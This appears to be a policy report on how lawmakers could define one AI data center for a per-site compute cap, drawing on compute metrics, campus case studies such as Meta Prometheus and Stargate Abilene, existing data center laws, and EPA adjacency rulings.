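# Defining the boundary of a single AI facility for a per-site compute cap

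## What is a per-site compute cap, and why does its boundary matter?

A per-site compute cap is a legal limit on the AI computing capacity that one facility may hold. "Compute" means computing power, which comes from specialized chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), that companies use to train and run AI models. The cap doesn't limit how many facilities a company may have, so its effect depends heavily on where one facility ends and another begins.

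A per-site compute cap limits processing speed, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), at a single location. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying AI treaties, distinguishes thresholds on processing speed from thresholds on total compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of an online essay, proposes both, with a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP on the computation behind any model's output and a ceiling of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on the rate of that computation. Because a per-site cap applies to a location instead of a model, it requires a defined boundary, and AI campuses do not have an obvious one.

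### From chip to campus

Chips sit in servers, and servers sit in racks, which are metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. Nvidia's standard AI rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large sites through satellite images and permits. Rows of racks fill a hall, one or more halls make up a building, and a group of buildings on the same or neighboring land is a campus.

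The term "data center" can refer to more than one of these levels. Data Center Map's *About our Data*, the guide to an industry directory, has a category for single buildings that contain several independently operated data centers. Epoch AI treats a group of nearby buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or an operator. A per-site cap applies to a "facility", and lawmakers have to decide what that includes.

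Networks join the hardware at every level, as Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes for the company's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Inside a rack, Nvidia's short-range NVLink connections give the GPUs 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth. Between racks, an Ethernet network carries 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) per second from GPU to GPU. A dedicated optical network links the sites, and Microsoft laid more than 120,000 miles of new fiber across the United States in one year.

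Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes the network connecting Prometheus, a one-gigawatt cluster that spans several data center buildings in Ohio. A layer of large switches, which Meta calls backend aggregation, connects the buildings' networks and connects whole regions to one another. Meta typically gives the network below this layer about 4.5 times as much capacity as the links into it. Data therefore moves more freely within a building's network than out of it, but chips in different buildings can still work together. Network capacity drops in steps, and those steps don't have to line up with building walls or property lines.

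### Measuring capacity

A cap needs a unit that works for different chips. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. Epoch AI's *Methodology* calculates it as follows:

H100e = (number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip) ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers. Epoch AI uses it because, as far as its researchers know, most of the largest training runs use it. The divisor, 1.979 × 10¹⁵, is half the figure on Nvidia's data sheet (3.958 × 10¹⁵), which assumes a shortcut ("sparsity") that most training does not use. For example, Epoch AI credits the first two operating buildings at Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that serves OpenAI, with 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which works out to about 254,700 H100e.

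The law would have to specify the formula for calculating H100 equivalents (H100e), because there is more than one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100e as 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit precision. This definition and Epoch AI's formula agree for the H100 itself, but a chip that runs 8-bit work no faster than 16-bit work would count for half as much under Epoch AI's formula.

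At half of peak speed, which Scher and colleagues treat as a realistic but optimistic rate of use, a facility of 1 million H100e would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁷ operations, the total in the *How to not build AGI* proposal. A per-site cap therefore slows a large training run but does not limit its final size.

The main alternative is IT power: the electric power available to servers, networking and storage, without cooling and other overhead. If the chips are known, Epoch AI estimates it as the number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14, where the last factor covers equipment outside the AI servers. Total facility power is IT power multiplied by a further overhead factor, for which Epoch AI's default is 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. At the two Abilene buildings, 206 megawatts of IT power corresponds to 288 megawatts in total. These figures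 are capacities, and actual consumption averages 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so a legal cap on consumption would permit more hardware than a cap on capacity set at the same number.

Measuring the cap in H100e rather than megawatts changes which sites exceed it. In Epoch AI's late-2026 figures, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and 818,000 H100e, while Abilene has 824 megawatts and 1,019,000 H100e. Only Abilene would exceed a cap of 1 million H100e, and only New Carlisle would exceed a cap of 1,000 megawatts.

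H100e better reflects what AI developers can do with a site, but outsiders often have to guess which chips are inside, and an operator can raise the figure by replacing old chips without changing the building. Power is easier to observe because satellite images show cooling equipment and substations. But Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80 percent of the time, so a site estimated at 800 megawatts could plausibly have 1,100. A fixed power cap also allows more computing over time if chips deliver more operations per watt.

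### One campus under several counting rules

Suppose the law caps a facility at 1 million H100e, and a company owns a campus of eight buildings with 150,000 H100e each, somewhat more than the Abilene average of 127,000. A second company runs two halls of 100,000 H100e each on the adjoining land.

| What the regulator counts as the facility | Capacity (H100e) | Result under a cap of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
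| Each building alone | 150,000 | Complies |
| The eight buildings together | 1,200,000 | 200,000 over |
| The eight buildings and the neighbor's two halls | 1,400,000 | 400,000 over |

The chips are the same in every row. If the regulator counts by building, the first company could add a hundred more buildings and never reach the cap. If the regulator counts everything on the adjoining plots, the second company becomes part of a facility that exceeds the cap, even though it has a fifth of the permitted capacity, and the law must also specify which of the two companies has to reduce its capacity.

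Meta's Prometheus is a real case of nearly the same size. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, the cluster is spread across weatherproof tents, conventional buildings and colocation facilities, where a landlord provides the building and power and the tenant brings the machines. Meta owns and uses the chips. Epoch AI projects 1,164,000 H100e by July 2028. About 219,000 of that is in three buildings named after Vantage, a data center developer. Without them the total is about 945,000, below the invented cap. The date of the count also matters, because the projection for July 2027, before the last six tents open, is 989,000.

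### Four tests for a boundary

Under a distance test, the regulator counts together all buildings that touch or are within a set distance of each other. In the invented example, this includes the neighbor's halls. A control test counts together everything that one person or company group has the power to run, which excludes the neighbor's halls. But the first company could then sell two of its buildings and comply because it had only 900,000 H100e left, even if the machines in all eight buildings kept working together.

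The question of timing is whether later phases count toward the same facility. If the company opens six buildings first and two more three years later, a regulator who assesses each phase separately counts 900,000 H100e and then 300,000, and never finds a breach. A connection test groups chips that share a network fast enough for joint work. Under this test, two separate networks of four buildings each would count as two facilities of 600,000 H100e each, even though the buildings are next to each other and have the same owner.

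Drafters can combine these tests. Each test added with "and" generally makes facilities smaller, while each test added with "or" makes them larger. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a 2026 US Senate bill from Sanders, uses "and". It requires that the sites be contiguous, adjacent or "otherwise connected", and that the same entity or corporate group own or operate them. Under that wording, the eight buildings are one data center and the neighbor is excluded. Scher and colleagues use "or" in their definition of a networked cluster, which groups chips that are physically co-located, have more than 25 gigabits per second of bandwidth between machines, or share workloads over a network. Ownership is not a test, so the neighbor might be included, depending on how broadly "co-located" is read.

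### The purpose decides which test fits

If lawmakers want to limit the largest training run, the natural test for the boundary is which computing hardware is connected, because one run can span several sites. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a speaker describes Fairwater as "a network of sites supporting that one job". Operators can also divide one large site among many unrelated workloads. Site size still matters for training. Epoch AI finds that larger sites make it easier to train more capable models, and that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

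In its background piece, Epoch AI expected training to stay mostly within single sites for about two years, because sites were growing fast enough to hold the largest runs, which it thought would need around 2.5 million H100e by then. A per-site cap of 1 million H100e would remove that reason. A developer who wanted 2.5 million would have to link at least three facilities, which would be lawful if the boundary depended on distance alone.

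Some people worry more about who holds computing capacity than about any particular training run. The AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) argues that compute expands the economic and political power of the firms with access to it. This concern suggests drawing the boundary by control, but it is unclear whether that means control of the building, the chips or their use. Epoch AI records chip owners and chip users separately, and notes that the chip owner may not own or operate the building. At Abilene, for example, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database, 86 have a named chip owner and only 71 have a named user. A per-site cap also limits a company's total capacity only indirectly, since a company with ten facilities just below the limit would hold almost ten times the cap.

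A physical perimeter makes inspection easier because an inspector can find it on a map and walk along it. Scher and colleagues want all clusters above 16 H100e housed in declared facilities that inspectors can reach, for example within 12 hours of an international airport, and they want few enough locations to monitor. They think sites above 100,000 H100e are hard to hide and intelligence services could probably find sites of about 10,000, but finding sites below 100 may be quite difficult.

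A per-site cap would spread chips across more sites, which conflicts with their plan to concentrate chips in fewer places. The conflict is modest with a cap as high as 1 million H100e because the resulting sites would still be conspicuous, but inspectors would have more of them to visit. A perimeter also encloses much besides chips. When Epoch AI traced the Abilene campus along the edge of the cleared land, the eight server buildings covered about a tenth of the area.

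### Two ways to get the boundary wrong

A boundary rule can wrongly treat separate facilities as one. While looking for the buildings of Meta's Prometheus data center in the New Albany Business Park, Epoch AI's researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft sites. A rule that groups all buildings within a large distance of each other could count the three companies' sites as a single facility. The first company to build would then use up the shared cap, and the others would be unable to expand even if their own capacity was small.

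The opposite error is to count one facility as several, which an operator can exploit by deliberately splitting a facility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training, which spreads one run over several clusters, may make even small clusters useful for large runs. Scher and colleagues try to close this gap in their draft treaty. Sets of chips below their threshold may stay outside declared facilities only if nobody networks them into a larger cluster or rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring. The parties also may not break up existing clusters to escape the rule.

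Reducing wrongful mergers of sites usually increases wrongful separations, and vice versa. Which error is worse depends partly on the purpose of the cap. If the cap is meant to limit training runs, missing a single link between two large campuses can defeat it. If it is meant to make inspection easier, the same mistake matters little as long as both campuses are declared and open to visits. Wrongful separations are also less likely to be reported. A company that loses capacity to a wrongful merger has a strong reason to appeal, but one that benefits from a wrongful separation has no reason to mention it and can design its next campus around the same gap.

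## How do AI rules, data center laws and datasets define one site?

Lawmakers who want a per-site cap can start from existing definitions from governments, a treaty proposal and a research group. These definitions serve other purposes, such as reporting, grid planning and statistics. Some rely on location and network links, some on electrical load, and some on groups of buildings. None comes from a law that limits computing capacity per site, so drafters who borrow the wording have to check how it works when companies benefit from keeping each site small on paper.

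### Location and network

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report the location and total computing power of large AI clusters. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, this applied to any cluster whose machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and together had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. "Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster, even without a direct link between A and C.

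The order did not define "datacenter", so the eight server buildings at Stargate Abilene could count as one cluster or eight. It also did not specify the precision of the operations. Its threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second is about 50,500 H100e by Epoch AI's 8-bit formula and about 101,000 by the 16-bit definition in the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues. Neither omission mattered much for reporting. An average Abilene building has about 127,000 H100e, more than either figure, so its owner would have had to report under any reading.

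In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a quarterly reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024) that raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the reference to a single datacenter. The proposal defined a cluster as any "set of machines transitively connected by data center networking" above that speed, with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second. It excluded sparsity and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but still did not specify the numerical precision.

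Without the single-datacenter condition, a chain of fast links could join several buildings, or even distant campuses, into one cluster. That depends on the meaning of "data center networking", which the proposal did not define. The explanatory part of the notice shortens the phrase to "networking", which favors the wider reading.

The proposal was also unclear about where to measure the 300 gigabits. Suppose ten cables of 100 gigabits per second each run between two halls. The halls are one cluster if the regulator adds up the cables, for a total of 1,000 gigabits per second, and two clusters if it looks at each cable separately. Under a cap, an operator would have a reason to buy many slow cables instead of a few fast ones.

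Ownership did not determine which machines formed a cluster, but it affected who had to report. The duty applied to a company "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. Two companies with 30,000 H100e each on a shared network could each argue that it possessed only half a cluster and that its half was below the threshold.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while the Commerce rule was still a proposal. The department had estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, so regulators gained little experience with either wording.

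The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues sets a far lower threshold. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as one above 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices, and requires it to be in a monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are either co-located or joined by a fast network, whereas the executive order requires both. Running at half of peak speed, 16 H100 chips would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the treaty prohibits training runs.

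Where one cluster ends hardly matters when the threshold is 16 H100e. A single standard Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs is well above that, so every AI hall needs monitoring whether inspectors count it alone or with its neighbors. The same definition would matter much more under a cap of 1 million H100e, where compliance often depends on whether two large buildings count as one site.

Two bills in the US Congress might seem likely places to find a definition. The data center moratorium bill from Sanders has one. Besides the requirement of connected sites under common ownership or operation, it has a third condition, which a project can meet in either of two ways:

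- The buildings and equipment serve to develop or operate AI models "at scale".
- They have a rated capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, and their design includes either racks that can receive at least 20 kilowatts or liquid cooling.

The bill applies to sites with one or several occupants. It does not define "site", and "otherwise connected" could refer to fiber, a shared power line or a private road. This vagueness does little harm in a moratorium, because the number of sites doesn't matter if nobody may build. The boundary would matter mainly for projects near 20 megawatts and for the Energy Department's quarterly reports, which would list each data center separately.

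*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill they introduced in September 2026, does not mention sites or data centers, so it does not help define a single site. It defines the banned systems by what they can do, such as matching or exceeding human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place.

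### Electrical load

State legislators who worry about the grid, water or household bills tend to define large data centers by their electrical load. Florida's SB 484 took effect in July 2026. According to the Florida State University College of Law, it applies to a "single location" with a data center and an expected monthly peak load of at least 50 megawatts, measured as the highest average over 15 minutes. The total includes the load of colocation tenants at that location but excludes the same customer's load at other locations.

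Florida therefore defines a data center by location rather than ownership. A landlord with five tenants of 12 megawatts each has a 60-megawatt data center, which the law covers. A company with two 40-megawatt buildings in different cities has 80 megawatts, but neither building qualifies. If the two buildings stood on opposite sides of a road, the words "single location" would not be enough to determine whether they count as one data center. The FSU College of Law notes that the distinction may be significant for projects with several entities, buildings, parcels or phases.

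Texas's SB 6 also leaves the extent of a site undefined. Its interconnection standards apply a 75-megawatt threshold to the total load at a single site.

Whether a developer wants its buildings counted as one facility depends on the purpose of the threshold. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, a White House executive order from July 2025, defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that requires more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. The definition does not specify how many buildings make a facility. Because the order aims to speed up permits, a developer with two 60-megawatt buildings would want the government to count them together. Under Florida's law or a compute cap, the same developer would want them counted separately. Wording that works well in a law that offers benefits has therefore not been tested against developers who try to split a site.

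### The point of interconnection

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has a more concrete test. *Data center site selection strategy update* (Prisco, 2026), a law firm's client alert, describes NERC's plan to register a new class of "Computational Load Entity", which would cover end users and hosts with at least 20 megawatts of total connected capacity, including at least 1 megawatt of IT load, at a single point of interconnection of 60 kilovolts or more. Prisco expects enforceable duties to start in 2027.

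The point of interconnection is where a site's wiring joins the public grid. It makes sense as a unit for grid operators because the grid loses all the load behind a connection if everything there switches off at once, whoever owns the machines. The connection is also a physical object with a utility contract, so a regulator can find it and read its capacity without interpreting a word like "location".

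For computing capacity, however, the test can fail in two ways. In the table, the invented company has eight buildings of 150,000 H100e each, next to a neighbor with two halls of 100,000 each. The total is the same in every row, and only the wiring changes.

| Grid connections | H100e behind each connection | Result under a cap of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One connection for all ten | 1,400,000 | 400,000 over |
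| One for the eight buildings, one for the neighbor | 1,200,000 and 200,000 | First is 200,000 over |
| One for four buildings and the neighbor, one for the other four | 800,000 and 600,000 | Both comply |

In the first row, the test merges two unrelated companies because they share a substation. This could easily happen in a colocation building, where the landlord arranges the power and the tenants may be competitors. The third row has both errors. The test puts the neighbor in the same facility as half of the first company's buildings and counts the other half as a separate facility, even if all eight buildings work on the same training run.

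An operator who wants the third arrangement can afford to build it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts the capital cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion, and a second substation would be a small part of that. Operators also have innocent reasons to add a second connection, such as protection against a line failure, so having one is not by itself a sign of evasion.

On-site power creates another gap. Prisco reports that developers in constrained markets wait about five to seven years for a grid connection, and that many are turning to gas turbines, fuel cells and other on-site generation. A hall that runs entirely on its own generation has no point of interconnection, so a test based on the grid would miss it. For a hall that also takes some power from the grid, the connection reflects only part of its capacity.

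### Utah's combined test

The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Definition (proposed)* (2026), a draft that a legislative committee heard in August 2026, addresses several of these problems. It defines a facility as a building, part of a building, or two or more buildings that meet two conditions. The same person, or persons under common control, must own or operate the buildings and must run them as an integrated system with a common power supply, common cooling or water equipment, or a private network. The buildings can be on one parcel or several.

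Under this wording, the invented company could not divide its campus by adding a substation, because shared cooling or a private network would still connect the buildings. The neighbor would remain separate because nobody controls both companies. The draft has no distance limit and does not require the parcels to touch, so two campuses at opposite ends of the state could be one facility if the same company ran them as an integrated system over private fiber.

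The draft is less clear about colocation. Suppose a landlord owns a building with five tenants of 30 megawatts each. The whole building, at 150 megawatts, would be a "Category 2" data center, the draft's class for 100 megawatts or more. But a facility can also be "a portion of a building", and each tenant's portion would be in Category 1, which runs from 10 to 100 megawatts. The draft has no rule for choosing between the two classifications.

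The draft also uses an unusual measure of size, electrical load capacity, which is the power a data center has contracted to receive plus the rated capacity of the on-site generators that serve it. This measure therefore counts the power that sites make for themselves. However, the draft treats backup generators as part of the data center and does not exclude them from the sum. Epoch AI notes that operators often size their backup generators to carry the site's full peak load. On a plain reading, a data center with a 60-megawatt contract and 60 megawatts of diesel backup would have a capacity of 120 megawatts, although it can never use more than 60 at a time.

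The load thresholds in all of these texts are small compared with a cap of 1 million H100e. At Abilene's ratio of computing capacity to total facility power, NERC's 20 megawatts corresponds to about 18,000 H100e, Florida's 50 to about 44,000, Texas's 75 to about 66,000, and the 100 megawatts in Utah and in the White House order to about 88,000. One average Abilene building, at 144 megawatts, exceeds all of them, so officials can usually establish that a huge campus is covered by looking at a single building and rarely need to work out where the campus ends.

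### Groups of buildings

The European Union's data center reporting rules apply to operators once installed IT power reaches 500 kilowatts. The rules define a data center as "a structure or group of structures" that houses, connects and operates computer systems and related equipment. A data center can therefore have several buildings, but the definition does not specify how close they must be, whether they need the same owner or whether a network has to connect them.

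Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as enacted in 2023, uses nearly the same phrase with a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts. Two of its details would be useful in a cap. It measures non-redundant connection capacity, so a backup supply line does not double the figure, whereas backup generators can double it in Utah's draft. It also sets separate duties for data center operators and for those who run IT equipment inside, so a regulator can treat a colocation building as one place without treating its tenants as one company.

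The European wording can be loose because its purpose is mostly to collect data on energy use. National totals come out the same whether an operator files one report for a campus or four. Under a cap of 1 million H100e, however, a campus with 1.6 million would exceed the limit if reported as one site but comply if reported as four sites of 400,000.

Epoch AI uses a fuller definition for its dataset. The buildings must be near each other, have the same hardware owner or facility operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. Epoch sets no hard limit on distance, but its rule of thumb is less than 10 kilometers. The buildings "may or may not be networked together", which is almost the reverse of the Commerce Department's proposal, whose definition depended only on the network and the total capacity.

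This suits a dataset of places, because a reader who wants to know how much hardware is in New Albany or Abilene does not need to know how the operators cabled it.

Treating buildings as one site if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator is useful, but the rule could reach too far in a law. It keeps Meta's chips in New Albany together even though some are in other companies' buildings. Read literally, though, it would also combine three competing tenants if one landlord operated a building for each of them within 10 kilometers. Epoch AI's researchers can use their judgment in such a case, but a company about to sign a lease needs to know in advance whether the buildings would count as one site.

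Outsiders also have trouble finding out who owns the hardware. On October 30, 2026, Epoch AI changed the listed chip owner at a site in Ulanqab, China, from VNET to ByteDance, and named Meta as the chip owner at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. It marked both entries as speculative. In the same revision, it lowered the projected capacity of the Cedar Rapids site from 3,669,000 to 2,251,000 H100e. Epoch AI often infers the type of chips from their owner, so a wrong guess about ownership can distort both the site's boundary and its estimated capacity. A regulator could remove much of this problem by requiring companies to disclose the owner.

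### Why Meta Prometheus left Epoch AI's top five and came back

Meta Prometheus shows how a site's recorded size can change while its definition stays the same. In June 2026 Epoch AI ranked it as the largest operating AI data center by computing capacity, with about 760,000 H100e from May 28. On November 27 it was missing from the five largest by either IT power or computing capacity. Three days later Epoch AI ranked it fourth by both, with 676 megawatts of IT power and 770,000 H100e.

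Prometheus narrowly missed the November 27 list. It had 471 megawatts, while the fifth-largest site by power, DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, had 473. That gap is far smaller than the usual error in Epoch AI's power estimates. The gap in computing capacity was wider, with 536,000 H100 equivalents at Prometheus and 637,000 at a Google site in Pryor.

By October, Epoch AI had lowered its figure for late May from about 760,000 to 419,000 H100e because it had revised its estimate of which buildings were running. Its notes on a satellite image from May 18 describe one group of Meta's tents as structurally complete but not yet operating. Infrared drone video from August 31 showed heat from the roof vents of four of the six tents beside a gas plant called Socrates South. The plant appeared to be running at about 69 percent of its rated capacity, which is consistent with four of the six tents operating.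 Epoch AI counted only those four.

The site returned to the list because of a projection. Documents about two gas plants gave start dates in late 2026, and Epoch AI had projected that eight more tents would begin operating on November 30. On that date, the total rose to 770,000 H100e. That is close to the June figure of 760,000, so Epoch AI had probably counted roughly the same buildings in June, about six months too early.

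The list of buildings changed once in 2026, before these events. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the researchers removed five ordinary Meta data centers and the first tent from it on April 10. An industry expert familiar with the project had told them that the five buildings were not the ones Meta had refitted with 129,000 H100 chips, and that the tent was not for AI. The projected final capacity fell from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

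The researchers revised their estimate for Prometheus because they had learned more about what was inside the buildings. Their definition, which covers only buildings with AI hardware, stayed the same. Under a cap of 1.1 million H100e, one expert's information would have moved Prometheus from a projected breach to compliance, even though no one had moved a chip. A regulator who counts only AI buildings therefore also needs the right to inspect all the others.

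### Prometheus under each definition

Prometheus runs the full length of the New Albany Business Park. It includes the three Vantage buildings and one that QTS owns. The table applies the main definitions to Prometheus as if each were in force in Ohio.

| Definition | What counts as one site | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Machines in "a single datacenter" on a fast network | Whether a row of buildings along a business park is a single datacenter |
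| Commerce proposal | All machines with links above 300 gigabits per second | Whether links between buildings are "data center networking" |
| Moratorium bill | Buildings and equipment on connected sites with a common owner or operator | Whether Vantage's buildings belong with Meta's racks inside them |
| Florida | Everything at a "single location", including tenants | How far the location extends |
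| NERC | Everything behind one grid connection | How to treat tents with their own gas plants |
| Utah draft | Buildings under common control that share power, cooling or a private network | Whether Meta or its landlord "operates" a colocation hall |
| Epoch AI | Nearby buildings with Meta's AI chips | Which buildings contain AI chips |

Whether Prometheus complies with a cap of 1 million H100e could depend on how the rule treats ownership. Its projected total is 1,164,000 H100e with the Vantage buildings and less than 1 million without them. Epoch AI includes those buildings because its rule is based on who owns the chips, but a law based on who owns or operates the building would exclude them.

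A test based on power connections could divide the campus further. Prometheus is due to have three sets of six tents, and each set would have its own gas plant and hold about 175,000 H100e. If the regulator treated each set and its plant as a separate facility, the remaining buildings would hold about 639,000 H100e in total. No part of Prometheus would then come near the cap, even if Meta ran all of its buildings as one cluster.

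## How close must buildings be to count as one site?

Most of the definitions that a compute cap could borrow give no distance, and Epoch AI's 10 kilometers is only a rule of thumb for a dataset. Under two older bodies of US law, officials have had to decide how far apart buildings can stand and still count as one site. One is air pollution law, which applies to factories, oil wells and data centers that run their own generators. The other is a part of energy law that gives benefits to small renewable power plants. Under both, a company usually gains if officials count its buildings separately, as it would under a cap, so companies have had reason to test the wording for more than forty years.

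### The three-part test for air permits

The Clean Air Act sets stricter requirements for large sources of pollution than for small ones. A company needs a New Source Review permit before it builds a major source and a Title V permit to operate one. Under Title V, a source is major if it emits, or could emit, at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year. Two neighboring plants that could each emit 60 tons are therefore minor sources unless officials count them together as one major source of 120 tons.

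The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) combines polluting activities into one "stationary source" only if they meet three conditions, which Idsal (2019), in *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations*, set out for the agency's regional offices:

- The activities belong to the same industrial grouping, meaning that they share a two-digit code in the government's Standard Industrial Classification.
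- They are on "contiguous or adjacent properties".
- The same person, or persons under common control, controls them.

The test goes back to *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), in which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed EPA's earlier rules. The judges allowed EPA to combine industrial activities based on factors such as proximity and ownership. But the combined activities had to fit the ordinary meaning of the statute's words, such as "building" and "facility", and EPA had to give companies clear notice of what it would count as one source.

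EPA responded in 1980 with the three-part test. It concluded that proximity and ownership alone would often combine operations that people ordinarily regard as separate, so it added the industry code to get closer to a "common sense notion of a plant". The agency had also considered asking whether operations depend on each other, but rejected that idea as "highly subjective" and likely to draw its staff into a lot of detailed analysis.

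The industry code would rarely help define a site for a compute cap, because two AI halls would nearly always have the same code. The remaining criteria are adjacency and control. EPA set no distance for adjacency in 1980. It said only that it did not intend to combine operations many miles apart, such as those along the same pipeline or transmission line.

### Can a link make distant properties adjacent?

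EPA officials soon began to consider operational links anyway when deciding whether two properties were adjacent. The Sixth Circuit rejected this practice in *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States EPA* (2012), and many of the officials' decisions appear in that ruling.

| Sites | Distance (miles) | Link | EPA's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bulk gas terminals (1999) | 0.9 | None | Separate |
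| Two car plants (1981) | 1 | Dedicated railroad, joint operation | One source |
| Two facilities with no physical connection (2010) | 3 | Daily transport of materials | One source |
| Two steel mill sites (1998) | 3.7 | Interdependent operations | One source |
| Brewery and landfarm (1996) | 6 | Landfarm integral to the brewery | One source |
| Pump station and production site (1997) | 21.5 | Channel that carries raw materials | One source |
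| Mine and processing plant (1999) | 35 to 40 | Pipeline | Distance alone does not rule out one source |

The two gas terminals are the closest pair in the table, yet they are the only pair that EPA treated as separate sites. In practice, the link between two sites mattered far more than the distance between them.

Summit Petroleum owned a plant in Rosebush, Michigan, that removed hydrogen sulfide from natural gas. The gas came from about a hundred wells spread over 43 square miles, between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant. Summit also owned the underground pipelines that connected the wells to the plant, but not the land in between, and none of the well sites bordered the plant or each other.

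The plant alone could emit just under 100 tons of pollutants a year, and adding any one of the wells would have pushed it over the threshold. Both sides agreed that Summit controlled all the equipment, that the equipment belonged to one industry, and that the properties did not touch. They disagreed only about the word "adjacent". EPA decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2010, that the plant and wells were one source because they worked together to make a single product.

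Two of the three judges rejected that reasoning. They consulted dictionaries, which define "adjacent" in terms of physical nearness, and concluded that the purpose of two facilities does not affect whether they are near each other. EPA had argued that a mile is close for someone driving between two properties but not for someone throwing a softball. The judges replied that distance determines whether a particular activity is possible between two places, and that the places are equally near or far whether or not the activity happens. They also pointed out that EPA had rejected a functional test in 1980, and they considered the agency's decades of contrary practice an error.

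The majority was also struck by how much time and effort EPA's decision had taken. Summit and state officials had asked for it in January 2005, and EPA answered nearly five years later, after at least 25 conference calls. EPA had wanted to avoid that kind of burden when it wrote the test.

Judge Karen Nelson Moore, dissenting, agreed that adjacency is about physical distance, but argued that the word does not specify how near is near enough, and that a working link can help answer that. EPA had not ignored distance, since it had noted a dozen or more wells within a mile of the plant. The link was also easy to establish, because every well supplied this plant and no other. If officials could not consider the link, Moore wrote, they might need to make more than a hundred decisions about distance, one for each well. Companies could also "gerrymander" their way out of regulation by spacing their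 wells or leaving strips of other people's land between them.

That last objection applies to a compute cap, because a developer who knows that only distance counts could avoid the cap by buying two plots with a gap between them. But the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group on the majority's side, told the court that pipelines connect nearly every oil and gas facility to others, so a test based on links has no natural limit. Fiber also connects nearly every data center to others, so a functional test for AI sites would have to specify which links count.

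The court sent the case back to EPA to judge the wells' physical proximity, without ruling that they were too far away. The plant was so close to the threshold that a single adjacent well would have made it a major source. Likewise, if a campus is just below a compute cap, counting one small hall across the road could put it over.

EPA at first applied the ruling only in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, and kept considering functional links elsewhere. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit struck down that arrangement because EPA's regulations required uniform national policy, but it did not decide what "adjacent" means.

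### A quarter mile for oil and gas

EPA's *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units in the Oil and Natural Gas* (2016) describes how the agency arrived at the fixed distance it set for the oil and gas industry that year. EPA had preferred to combine all equipment within a quarter mile that had the same controller and industry code, partly because it believed that several states already did so. Commenters explained that those states actually used the quarter mile as an outer limit and decided case by case which equipment within it to combine.

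EPA changed the rule accordingly. Equipment on the same surface site, such as one gravel pad, counts as adjacent. Equipment on separate surface sites within a quarter mile counts as adjacent only if the sites share equipment needed to process or store oil or gas. Surface sites more than a quarter mile apart do not count as adjacent, whatever they share. EPA also rejected an option that would have let officials combine more distant sites that had an exclusive working relationship.

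To apply the rule, a company planning a new well draws a circle with a quarter-mile radius around the center of the proposed well site. If the company already owns a storage tank inside the circle and will use it for the new well's oil, EPA counts the tank's emissions together with the well's. If the new well's only connection to an older one is that both feed the same pipeline, EPA counts the two wells separately.

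The closest equivalent of a storage tank on an AI campus is probably a shared cooling plant or substation, while a fiber link resembles the common pipeline. If a compute cap copied the rule, it would treat two nearby halls as one site when they share cooling water but do unrelated work, and as separate sites when they train one model over fiber but have their own cooling and power. Lawmakers who want to limit training runs would want the opposite result in both cases.

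Where the measurement starts also matters more for data centers than for wells. The EPA measures from the center of the equipment on each surface site, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Finalizes Source Determination Rule for Oil and Gas Sector* (2016). Suppose two halls, each 1,000 feet long, stand end to end with a 400-foot gap between them. Their centers are 1,400 feet apart, slightly more than the 1,320 feet in a quarter mile. A center-to-center rule would therefore treat them as separate sites, and a company that built longer halls could put them even closer together and still have them count separately.

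### EPA's 2019 memorandum and data centers

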